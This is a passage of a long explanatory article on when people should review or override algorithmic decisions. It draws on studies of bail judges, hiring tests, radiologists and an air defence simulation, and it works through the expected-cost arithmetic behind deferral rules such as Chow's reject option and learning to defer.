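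A person can agree with a computer often without showing automation bias. If a program is right 93% of the time and a person without it is right 84% of the time, always following the program is a sensible choice, even though the person will repeat all its errors. A better test is whether the person departs from the program more often when it is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors failed this test, because they were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

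### An aid that was right 93% of the time

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how much of a good aid's value people use. Across three experiments, 113 people judged whether speckled images were mostly orange or mostly blue, which was hard because the colours were split 52 to 48. On some trials, they first saw the answer of an aid that was right 93% of the time. They knew this figure, and learned after every trial whether their own answer was right.

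The researchers measured how well someone separates the two kinds of image by sensitivity,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of orange images called orange, the false-alarm rate is the share of blue images called orange, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 is guessing. In the first experiment, participants working alone had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, which gives a d′ of about 2. The aid's d′ was 3. If two sources make independent errors, the best way of combining them has a d′ equal to

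√(2² + 3²) = 3.6.

The table converts these figures to accuracy, assuming that orange and blue images are equally common.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 84% |
| Person who sees the aid's answer | 90% |
| Aid alone | 93% |
| Best combination of person and aid | 96% |

The aid improved people's judgement, but on average they would have done better by copying its answer every time. The other two experiments gave nearly the same figures, although in one of them participants won or lost points for each answer.

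In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, but this had no measurable benefit over a plain "orange" or "blue". The number should have helped a lot, because people could have trusted their own eyes when it was low and the aid when it was high. One possible reason it didn't is that the researchers told participants only that higher numbers were more reliable. Based on how the researchers generated the numbers, 0.2 meant that the aid was 65% likely to be right, and 2.14 meant 99.8%. Showing those percentages might have worked better, but the researchers did not try it.

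### Hiring against the test

People at work may have a good deal of information that the algorithm lacks, so their overrides could be better than those of laboratory participants, whom researchers can prevent from having such information. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

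The test contained useful information. Locations adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it, and they found that using it increased the time workers stayed by about 25%. Longer stays matter to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

An exception means hiring a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one goes unhired. The researchers divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants. For example, if three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, the manager has passed over two greens for a yellow, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the rate is one third. The average rate was 22%.

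Among 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. The researchers found no sign that these workers were more productive while they stayed, although they had output figures for only about a quarter of the workers. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have had better hires.

The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers, so a manager who offered a job to a green applicant, was turned down and then hired a yellow one appears to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing managers who had similar applicants. Their result concerns managers' overall habits, so some individual exceptions may well have been good decisions.

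### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a computed risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime. The judge's overrides are hard to evaluate for two reasons. A judge may release more people than the algorithm recommends because the judge values liberty more, not because the judge predicts risk badly. And if the judge detains someone, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released.

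Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with the first problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, they compare that group with the 70% whom the algorithm rates as safest. For the second problem, they relied on the court in their study, in a large mid-Atlantic city, assigning cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges therefore release many defendants of the kind that strict judges detain, and researchers can extend the pattern across judges to estimate how the defendants who were not released would have behaved.

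On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual rate. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random, and about 90% did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better, but *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, points out that the study had only 62 judges, so this group is about six people.

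The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked alike on paper, so a court couldn't identify the good ones by counting their overrides. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

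The published version, from September 2025, has the same main result, but a randomised trial in Wisconsin complicates it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that showing a risk score's recommendations to a judge did not make bail decisions more accurate, but that following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The two studies tested different algorithms and made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, whereas the Wisconsin study used the recommendations unchanged. This difference matters because an algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend detaining too many or too few.

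### When the displayed score is wrong

Reviewers did better in a child protection office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker uses a computed risk score to help decide whether to send the case for investigation. For a time, a technical fault put wrong inputs into some of the calculations, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

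The workers had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. The people who judged speckled images had no comparable information. The fault was also in how the data were gathered, which a person can often spot more easily than a slightly wrong weight.

A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* goes further and concludes that workers and the tool together did better than either people or an automatic system alone. Its evidence is that a larger share of the investigated families received services after the county introduced the tool. That supports a comparison with the earlier procedure, but not with an automatic system, because the county never let the tool decide by itself.

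### Radiologists and double counting

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without a program's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, so that the value of each could be measured separately. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the clinical history.

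The experiment also showed that the radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and that they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. The second mistake is the double counting described earlier, which makes people too certain when they and the program agree. The researchers calculated that unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would be best to give most X-rays to either a radiologist or the program, but not both.

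### What the combined experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were in tasks that required choosing among given answers, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, showed signs of a gain.

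Combining people with an AI system usually improved results when the people were more accurate than the system, and usually worsened them when the system was more accurate. This fits the override arithmetic, since a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to find. It also suggests that the average result of overriding will get worse as systems improve, unless reviewers have information that the systems lack. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many used systems much weaker than current ones.

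Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a strict standard. An organisation that has not measured both may not know which is better, and combining them could keep it from relying on the worse one alone.

Research on courts has found similar results, though much of it is weak. *Man and machine* describes a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted better than those who did not, but clearly worse than the algorithm. In another laboratory study, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice led people to change their prediction in only 7% of cases. In a field trial, judges followed a risk score's recommendation 70% of the time. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias.

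### What the reviewer sees, and when

Small changes in presentation can alter decisions even when the prediction stays the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases and not in others. The algorithm's predictions did not change (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*), but in borderline cases, recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge may find the release easier to defend if it followed a recommendation.

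Fear of blame can also make people more likely to accept a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the judges were not using the algorithm better by agreeing with it more often.

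The order of work matters too, at least in principle. Barot compares several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Computer answers first, person accepts or rejects | Quick | The answer may become an anchor that the person adjusts too little |
| Computer only raises an alert, person checks it | Little work for the person | Nobody checks cases the computer misses |
| Person judges first, then sees the computer's answer | Person forms an independent opinion | Person may be unwilling to change it |
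| Person and computer judge separately, a third party settles disagreements | Neither influences the other | Needs another reviewer |

Barot favours the two arrangements in which the person judges independently, provided the person is still willing to reconsider. The evidence that order makes a large difference is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley, whose participants saw the aid's answer first, cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on an aid about equally whether its answer came before or after the image. Showing more information on the screen does not reliably help either. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence ratings significantly changed how well people and aids performed together.

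Judging first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the computer's answer, which is useful even if the final decision stays the same. Once the true outcomes are known, an organisation can count how often each reviewer's first answer was right when it differed from the computer's. It can also count how often the final overrides were right, separating those based on a new fact from those that only weighed the data differently. A reviewer who is often right at first but then gives way to the computer needs different help from one who often overrides it wrongly.

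## Choosing which cases go to a person

Having a person review every case is expensive and can make the results worse, as it did with most of the bail judges. To send only some cases to a person, an organisation needs a deferral rule, a formula or trained model that selects them.

### The basic calculation

Suppose that the computer is right about a case with probability c, an error costs L, the reviewer is wrong with probability e, and a review costs R. Accepting the computed result has an expected cost of (1 − c)L. Sending the case to the reviewer costs eL + R, because the organisation pays for the review and the reviewer still makes some mistakes. Review is the cheaper choice when

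(1 − c)L > eL + R, or c < 1 − e − R/L.

If an error costs 100, a review costs 2 and the reviewer errs 5% of the time, the confidence threshold for accepting a result is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 93%. Accepting a result with 90% confidence has an expected loss of 10, while reviewing it has an expected loss of 7 (2 for the review and 5 for reviewer errors), so the case should go to the reviewer. At 97% confidence, the expected loss is 3, so the organisation should accept the result.

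The savings can be large. Suppose the computer is 99% sure of 800 cases and 80% sure of another 200.

| Who decides | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Computer decides all 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Reviewer decides all 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Reviewer decides the 200 unclear cases | 2,200 |

More serious errors justify more review, but only up to a point. As L grows, R/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches 1 − e, which is 95% here. It makes no sense to replace an answer that is 97% likely to be right with one that is 95% likely to be right, however serious an error would be. A reviewer who starts from the computer's answer and changes it only for a good reason may have a lower e, which would raise the threshold.

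The error rate used to set the threshold has to be the reviewer's error rate on the cases sent for review, which are often harder than average. If the reviewer gets 15% of those cases wrong, the threshold falls from 93% to 83%.

In the air defence simulation, an operator who follows the side of the screen is right more often than the computer when its four cues are tied or split three to one, but less often when they are unanimous. If operator time is not a constraint, the operator should therefore decide all but the unanimous cases. Sending the operator only the ties, about 35% of aircraft, raises accuracy from 64.8% to 73.8%. Adding the three-to-one cases increases the operator's share to 84% of aircraft but raises accuracy only to 77.2%.

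### Chow's reject option

This calculation goes back to machines that read printed characters. Worn printing and electrical noise made some characters hard to recognise, and a wrong character could do more harm than a blank. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) worked out how to minimise the expected loss if the machine could reject a character instead of naming it. He also considered how to make the fewest errors for a given rejection rate.

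Highleyman (1962) restated the problem for the case where an error costs more than a rejection and a correct answer costs nothing. The machine should then reject a character when the probability of its best answer is below

1 − (cost of a rejection / cost of an error).

This is the earlier formula with e set to zero. With costs of 2 and 100, the threshold is 98%. The formula leaves out what happens to rejected characters, so if a clerk reads them and sometimes gets them wrong, the designer has to include those mistakes in the cost of rejection.

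*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that a designer can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold from 90% to 91% makes the machine reject another 1,000 characters. Its answer for each had a 90% to 91% probability of being correct, so about 95 of those answers would have been wrong. If the machine's probabilities are accurate, adding up the errors in all the higher steps gives the number that remain at any threshold, without anyone checking the answers.

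### Accept, reject or review

Many programs report the probability of one particular answer, such as that a payment is fraudulent. A bank can then set two thresholds for that probability. Its program lets a payment through if the probability is below the lower threshold, blocks it if the probability is above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to a person. With the costs from the first example, the thresholds are 7% and 93%.

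Unequal costs move both thresholds. Let p be the probability of fraud, F the cost of blocking an honest payment and M the cost of missing a fraud. If the reviewer is equally likely to err on honest and fraudulent payments, a review has an expected cost of

R + e × [pM + (1 − p)F].

The lower threshold is the value of p at which this equals pM, the expected cost of letting the payment through. The upper threshold is the value at which it equals (1 − p)F, the expected cost of blocking the payment. The table again uses a review cost of 2 and an error rate of 5%.

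| Cost of blocking an honest payment | Cost of missing a fraud | Let through below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 7% | 93% |
| 100 | 900 | 0.8% | 66% |
| 900 | 100 | 34% | 99.2% |

When a missed fraud is the worse error, the bank should have a person check payments with only a 1% chance of fraud. At 70%, it should block the payment without a review. The reviewer would wrongly clear one fraud in 20, losing the bank 900 each time, and these losses outweigh the benefit of saving honest payments.

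An organisation may instead be able to review only a fixed number of cases. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show that to get as many correct decisions as possible, it should review the cases nearest 50% first. A perfect reviewer prevents one error for every two cases reviewed at 50%, but only one for every 20 at 95%. Widening the review band therefore brings smaller gains each time. An imperfect reviewer prevents fewer errors, but the order stays the same if the reviewer's error rate is the same for all cases.

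The order changes if the organisation measures success differently. A common measure, F1, combines the share of fraud alerts that are right with the share of frauds caught, and does not count honest payments correctly let through. The cut-off that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1 score. If that score is 0.8, the cut-off is 40%, and the most useful reviews are no longer centred on 50%.

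Muric and Minton tested pairs of thresholds on 10,000 simulated cases at a time, assuming perfect calibration and perfect reviewers. The upper threshold had little effect on the number of true positives, which they attributed to most scores being close to 0 or 1. A simpler explanation is that a fraud counts as a true positive whether the program or a perfect reviewer blocks it, so the upper threshold cannot change the number. Blocking every payment would also maximise true positives, so a designer choosing thresholds has to count false alarms too.

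### When the confidence is wrong

Poor calibration puts cases on the wrong side of these thresholds. In the basic calculation, a review costs 7 and the threshold is 93%. If a program reports 95% confidence for cases in which it is right only 85% of the time, the organisation accepts those results at an expected loss of 15 each, when it could have paid 7 for a review. If the program reports 90% for cases in which it is right 97% of the time, the organisation pays 7 to review each one, when accepting the result would have meant an expected loss of 3.

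In both examples, the extra cost is 100 times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Small calibration errors therefore add little cost, because they change the decision only in cases where the two choices cost nearly the same. Large errors add much more, especially if the program is overconfident about a whole class of cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

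Past cases can show that a program is overconfident about low-flying aircraft, for example, but not how it will behave with a type of aircraft that those cases don't include. Its confidence may even be highest for the unfamiliar type. Suppose a program learns from aircraft flying at 400 to 800 km/h that the log odds of "hostile" are zero at 600 km/h and rise by 1 for every extra 100 km/h. At 800 km/h it reports a probability of 88%. For a new type of aircraft flying at 1,200 km/h, the same formula gives log odds of 6, or 99.8%, although the training data included nothing that fast. The program's confidence depends on how far an aircraft is from the boundary between friendly and hostile, and an unfamiliar aircraft can be far from it, so a rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would miss this one.

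A system can instead defer to a person whenever an input is unlike those with known answers. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) develops such a rule for answering customers' questions. A language model turns each question into a point, with similar questions close together. Once an expert has given several questions the same answer, the program marks out the smallest region without dents that contains all their points. It answers a new question only if the question's point falls inside one of these regions, and otherwise asks the expert.

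This program never gives a wrong answer if the expert is always right and the true region for each answer also has no dents. But the number of questions it can need to learn the regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d, roughly as e^d, which is about 22,000 for 10 dimensions and about 5 × 10²¹ for 50. Réveillard and colleagues therefore added a version with an adjustable setting that lets the program guess more often, which causes some errors.

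### Learning to defer

A designer can also train a program to decide which results to trust. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson compared a fixed threshold on a classifier's strongest output with a second neural network that took all the outputs and learned to accept or reject the answer. Both methods assess only the machine's performance, so they may send on cases that are just as hard for the reviewer, which wastes the review.

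Learning to defer takes the reviewer's errors into account as well. The training data must include the correct answer to each case and the answer an expert gave. Training looks for the classifier and the deferral rule that minimise the average of

(1 − d) × (computer's loss) + d × (expert's loss + R),

where d is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if it doesn't, and R is again the cost of a review. For a fixed classifier, the best possible deferral rule, known as the Bayes-optimal rule, is to defer when

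expected loss of the computer − expected loss of the expert ≥ R,

given everything the computer knows about the case. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, call this Chow's rule, although Chow's own version had no expert. It is the basic calculation with a separate error rate for each case. If review is free and all errors cost the same, the rule is simply to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the computer to be right.

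A confidence threshold treats two cases alike when the computer is equally confident in both, even if a person would be much more accurate on one of them. Suppose the computer has 90% confidence in its readings of a wrist X-ray and a chest X-ray, and the radiologist correctly reads 98% of such wrists but only 80% of such chests. If an error counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 2, accepting the computer's reading has an expected loss of 10 for either X-ray. The expected loss from sending the X-ray to the radiologist is 2 + 2 = 4 for the wrist and 20 + 2 = 22 for the chest, so only the wrist should go.

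David Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018. They showed that allowing for the expert's strengths and biases could make decisions more accurate and fairer than a fixed rejection rule, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026). Training was difficult because the count of errors changes in jumps and gives an algorithm no slope to follow. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag replaced the count with a smooth function. Their classifier has an extra label, "defer". Training always rewards a high score for the correct label, and also for "defer" on cases the expert got right. The program sends a case to the expert when "defer" has the highest score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this method leads to Bayes-optimal decisions.

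### Joint training or a rule added afterwards

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep. Suppose half of all cases are type A and half are type B, and an expert classifies 95% of type B correctly. A small classifier can get 85% of both types right, or 95% of A and 70% of B. Alone, the first option is better, with 85% right overall against 82.5%. If the expert takes every type B case, the second is better, with 95% right overall against 90%. A designer who chose the classifier before considering the expert would pick the first option, which is worse once the expert is included.

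But joint training needs the expert's answers for the training cases, and the designer may have to repeat it when the expert changes. The best result can also be very hard to compute. Muric and Minton cite a 2023 proof by Mozannar and colleagues that finding the best pair of a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large example in a reasonable time.

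Retraining a large model can be too expensive, so many recent methods keep the model fixed and train only the deferral rule. Soen and colleagues give every case two weights, one that is high where the model does well and one that is high where the expert does well. In one version, each weight is proportional to exp(−expected loss / γ), where γ is a chosen constant. The ratio of the model's weight to the expert's depends only on the difference between their expected losses, so deferring when the ratio is below a suitable threshold gives the Bayes-optimal rule. The version they use in practice is easier to train but only approximates that rule. In their tests it performed about as well as existing methods and was more reliable when they corrupted the data. An organisation can change how many cases it defers by moving the threshold, without retraining.

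With several reviewers, the best rule is to choose the one with the lowest expected total cost. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice of what information to buy for the reviewer. Suppose an error costs 100 and a credit report costs 3. Reviewer A errs on 8% of loan applications without the report and 6% with it, so A's expected cost is 8 without the report and 9 with it. Reviewer B errs on 10% without it and 3% with it, so B's expected cost is 10 without the report and 6 with it. The application should go to B with the report, although A is the better reviewer without it.

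### Calling a second person when the first disagrees with the machine

All these rules need a probability, a record of the expert's answers or both. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure that uses disagreement instead. A person and a machine judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

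Let h be the probability that a person is right and m the probability that the machine is right. If all errors are independent, the probability that the tree gives the right answer is

h² + 2hm(1 − h),

and the average number of people needed is

2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)].

A majority vote of three people has an accuracy of h² + 2h²(1 − h), so the tree is more accurate than the vote whenever the machine is more accurate than a person. If h is 80% and m is 85%, the tree is right 91.2% of the time and needs an average of 1.29 people per case. The vote is right 89.6% of the time and needs an average of 2.32 people, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree.

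The tree is also more accurate than the machine alone in this example. With people who are right 80% of the time, this holds only if the machine is right less than about 94% of the time. Above that, the second person wrongly overrules the machine too often.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets of human and machine answers.

| Task | Cases | People | Gain over the three-person vote (percentage points) |
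|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, images from a skin microscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 |
| Melanoma, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 online participants | 7.9 |
| Predicting rearrest | 1,000 | 400 online participants | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 online participants | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 online participants | 4.5 |

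The tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the vote and was more accurate than a vote of 15 people. However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. The tree's gain over the vote therefore came from including the machine, which was more accurate than the people voting. The tree is mainly useful where law or policy requires a person to approve each decision.

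The machine's threshold also controls which kind of error the tree makes. If the machine labels every mole a melanoma, only one of the two doctors has to confirm the diagnosis. If it labels every mole harmless, both doctors have to diagnose melanoma. A hospital can use settings in between to trade missed cancers against false alarms, which it cannot do by adjusting a simple vote.

When the first person and the machine make the same mistake, they agree, so the tree accepts the wrong answer and the second person never sees the case. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.2 × 0.15 = 3% of cases in the example above. If the machine is instead wrong in half of the cases the first person gets wrong, for example because the same moles are hard for both to classify, they share a mistake in 10% of cases. The tree's accuracy then falls from 91.2% to 87%, assuming the second person's errors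 are still independent.

The number of people needed also falls, from 1.29 to 1.15 per case, because there are fewer disagreements. An organisation that watched only its workload would think the procedure had improved. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more closely related to each other than to the machine's, which helps explain why replacing a person with a machine worked well. But people and machines agreed more often than expected from their accuracy alone.

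### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

A deferral rule that depends on the reviewer's error rate goes out of date when that rate changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy women in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. In an image-labelling project, they also found nine people who had passed the quality checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

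In the basic calculation, if the reviewer's error rate rises from 5% to 12%, the threshold falls from 93% to 86%. A system that kept the old threshold would still send the tired reviewer cases in which the computed result was 90% likely to be correct. Each review would have an expected cost of 14, compared with 10 for accepting the computed result.

Mou and colleagues trained a deferral rule that uses the reviewer's recent record and how accuracy varies over a session. They compared it with an ordinary rule that ignores time.

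| Task | Ordinary rule | Rule that follows the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling images, three reviewers (accuracy) | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients (AUROC) | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients (AUROC) | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Hateful messages, three patterns of change (accuracy) | 90.7%, 91.1%, 93.0% | 92.1%, 92.5%, 93.9% |

(AUROC measures how well the system ranks patients with a condition above those without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

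The reviewers in these tests were simulated, and for the X-rays the researchers exaggerated the changes over the week to make the methods easier to tell apart. When they replayed the real answers of the three people who had labelled images, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from learning the reviewer's usual pattern over time. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer's answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points when the reviewer followed that pattern, but feedback mattered more when the reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

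The system can learn how accurate a reviewer is only from the cases it sends them. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use the records of reviewers' accuracy to monitor individual workers.

### Reviewers who see too much of the same thing

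A deferral rule can also change the reviewer's accuracy by changing the mix of cases the reviewer sees. A program's confidence tends to be lower on kinds of cases that were rare in its training data, so it defers a larger share of them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral rules on chest X-rays. In the training data, 3.2% of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung. When the rules sent about 10% of all X-rays to a person, they sent 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

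The researchers then had 226 volunteers classify 150 deferred photographs of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Half the galaxies were smooth in one group, 90% in another, and 10% in the third. Nobody told the volunteers the proportions or whether their answers were right.

| Share of smooth galaxies | Smooth galaxies classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common, whereas research on airport screening has found that screeners tend to miss rare items. The mix had a significant effect on which kind people got wrong, but not on their overall accuracy, which was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with the uneven ones. Pesenti and colleagues think their volunteers expected a roughly even split and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. With the uneven mixes, a change of answer was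 more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical answers. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and trained reviewers who know what to expect may behave differently.

The result means that a rule designed to correct a program's weakness can replace it with a human one. Suppose a program correctly classifies 67% of the smooth galaxies it finds difficult, and people correctly classify 72%. If nearly all the deferred galaxies are smooth, people's accuracy may fall to 62%, so deferral would make the results five points worse instead of five points better. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that their cases may be unevenly mixed, though they did not test whether this helps. An organisation can at least measure its reviewers' error rate on the mix of cases the rule will send them, instead of on a balanced test set.

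## How time pressure, logistics and missing information change the division of work

A deferral rule can pick the right cases and still fail because the reviewer is too busy to look at them, can't get the records, or has no information that the computer doesn't. The 1985 air defence experiment varied how busy the operators were and gave them a cue that the computer lacked.

### Light and heavy traffic in the 1985 experiment

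In a study by Chinnis and colleagues, 24 paid novices each attended three two-hour sessions, one with the manual arrangement, one with override and one with screening. Under screening, the operator decided the ties, where two cues pointed one way and two the other.

After the practice aircraft, each session had one run in light traffic and one in heavy traffic. In light traffic a new aircraft appeared every 11 seconds, so about six were approaching at any moment. In heavy traffic one appeared every four seconds, and about 15 were approaching. The order of the arrangements and of the traffic levels varied between participants, so that practice or fatigue would not favour any of them.

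The researchers reported results only for the ties, 68 aircraft per run. The best answer for a tie is to follow the operator's extra cue, the side of the screen, so an answer that did this counted as optimal whether or not the aircraft turned out to be hostile. The figure for the computer alone is calculated from the fact that its four cues are no help in separating tied aircraft, so it would match the side of the screen half the time.

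| Optimal answers on ties | Manual | Screening | Override | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 74.6% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 50% |
| Heavy traffic | 61.3% | 70.9% | 64.5% | 50% |

An optimal answer is not always correct, because the side of the screen is itself right only 76% of the time. If a share s of the answers is optimal, the share that is correct is

0.76s + 0.24(1 − s).

The best score in the table, 74.6%, therefore means that operators correctly identified 62.8% of the tied aircraft, and the worst, 61.3%, means 55.9%.

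An operator who did nothing would have scored about 50% under every arrangement, so the operators' contribution is the part of their score above 50%. Heavy traffic cut that contribution from 24.6 points to 11.3 in the manual arrangement and from 21.7 to 14.5 in the override arrangement. With screening, it fell only from 22.2 to 20.9.

### Why screening kept its performance

In the override arrangement, the computer labelled each tied aircraft friendly or hostile at random and showed it with the same symbol as an aircraft whose four cues agreed. The operator had to read the cues for every aircraft to find the ties. In the screening arrangement, a tied aircraft appeared as "unknown", so the operator could go straight to it.

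Ties make up about 35% of aircraft, so the traffic rates give the average time between aircraft that needed the operator's attention.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Manual or override (every aircraft) | 11 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Screening (ties only) | 32 seconds | 12 seconds |

With screening, unclear aircraft in heavy traffic arrived at almost the same rate as all aircraft did in light traffic. The operators' scores were also similar, at 70.9% with screening in heavy traffic and 74.6% with the manual arrangement in light traffic. If a person needs ten seconds to judge an aircraft, only the rate of one aircraft every four seconds is too fast.

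Chinnis and colleagues also expected busy people to switch to simpler rules, such as relying on a single cue. In this task, relying only on the side of the screen would have done no harm, because that cue alone gives the optimal answer on every tie. Operators in heavy traffic must have relied on weaker cues or failed to reach some aircraft in time, but the published figures don't show which. Separate counts of misses and false alarms would help distinguish the two, because in the manual arrangement an unexamined aircraft flies on unharmed, so the only possible error is a miss.

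### How far the result can be trusted

In heavy traffic, screening was clearly better than the manual arrangement (p = .005), and 18 of the 24 participants scored higher with it. Its advantage over the override arrangement was only suggestive (p = .074). Thirteen participants did better with screening, seven with override, and four scored the same. Two participants accounted for more than half of the total difference. The participant with the best overall record, 91% optimal, gave 66 optimal answers out of 68 with override in heavy traffic and 54 with screening.

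The experiment also doesn't prove that heavy traffic left screening unharmed. The drop was too small to be statistically significant, but the individual scores are compatible with a true loss of up to about seven percentage points, which is as large as the loss measured for override. (The paper prints a test statistic of exactly zero for this comparison, which cannot be right because the two averages differ. Recalculating it from the individual scores gives about 0.46, still far from significant.)

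The restriction to ties matters more, because the computer is at chance on ties by construction, and anyone who learns what the side of the screen indicates will beat it. The computer alone is right 64.8% of the time over all aircraft, and the published results don't show whether the operators improved on that. The operators may have lost some of their gains by reversing correct labels on aircraft for which all four cues agreed.

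Another half of the aircraft had cues that split three to one. The operator should have reversed the computer's label on the two-fifths of these where the side of the screen contradicted it. Screening drew attention away from these aircraft by giving them a label, so it might have done worse on them than the manual arrangement. If screening and override were equally good on everything except ties, the advantage of screening in heavy traffic would be about 12 more correct identifications per 1,000 aircraft.

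Chinnis and colleagues called the study a pilot and its results tentative. All three later worked with Leonard Adelman and Kathryn Laskey on an experiment comparing displays for an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. In *Real-Time Expert-System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance*, Adelman, Cohen and colleagues (1993) again found that a display should direct operators to the cases where they are needed most. But on cases that were less critical and still important, operators did better with a display that let them choose where to look.

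The later result fits the concern about the three-to-one aircraft. A designer who uses screening should therefore give operators an easy way to call up cases the computer has not flagged, and should measure accuracy on both flagged and unflagged cases.

### Time as a budget

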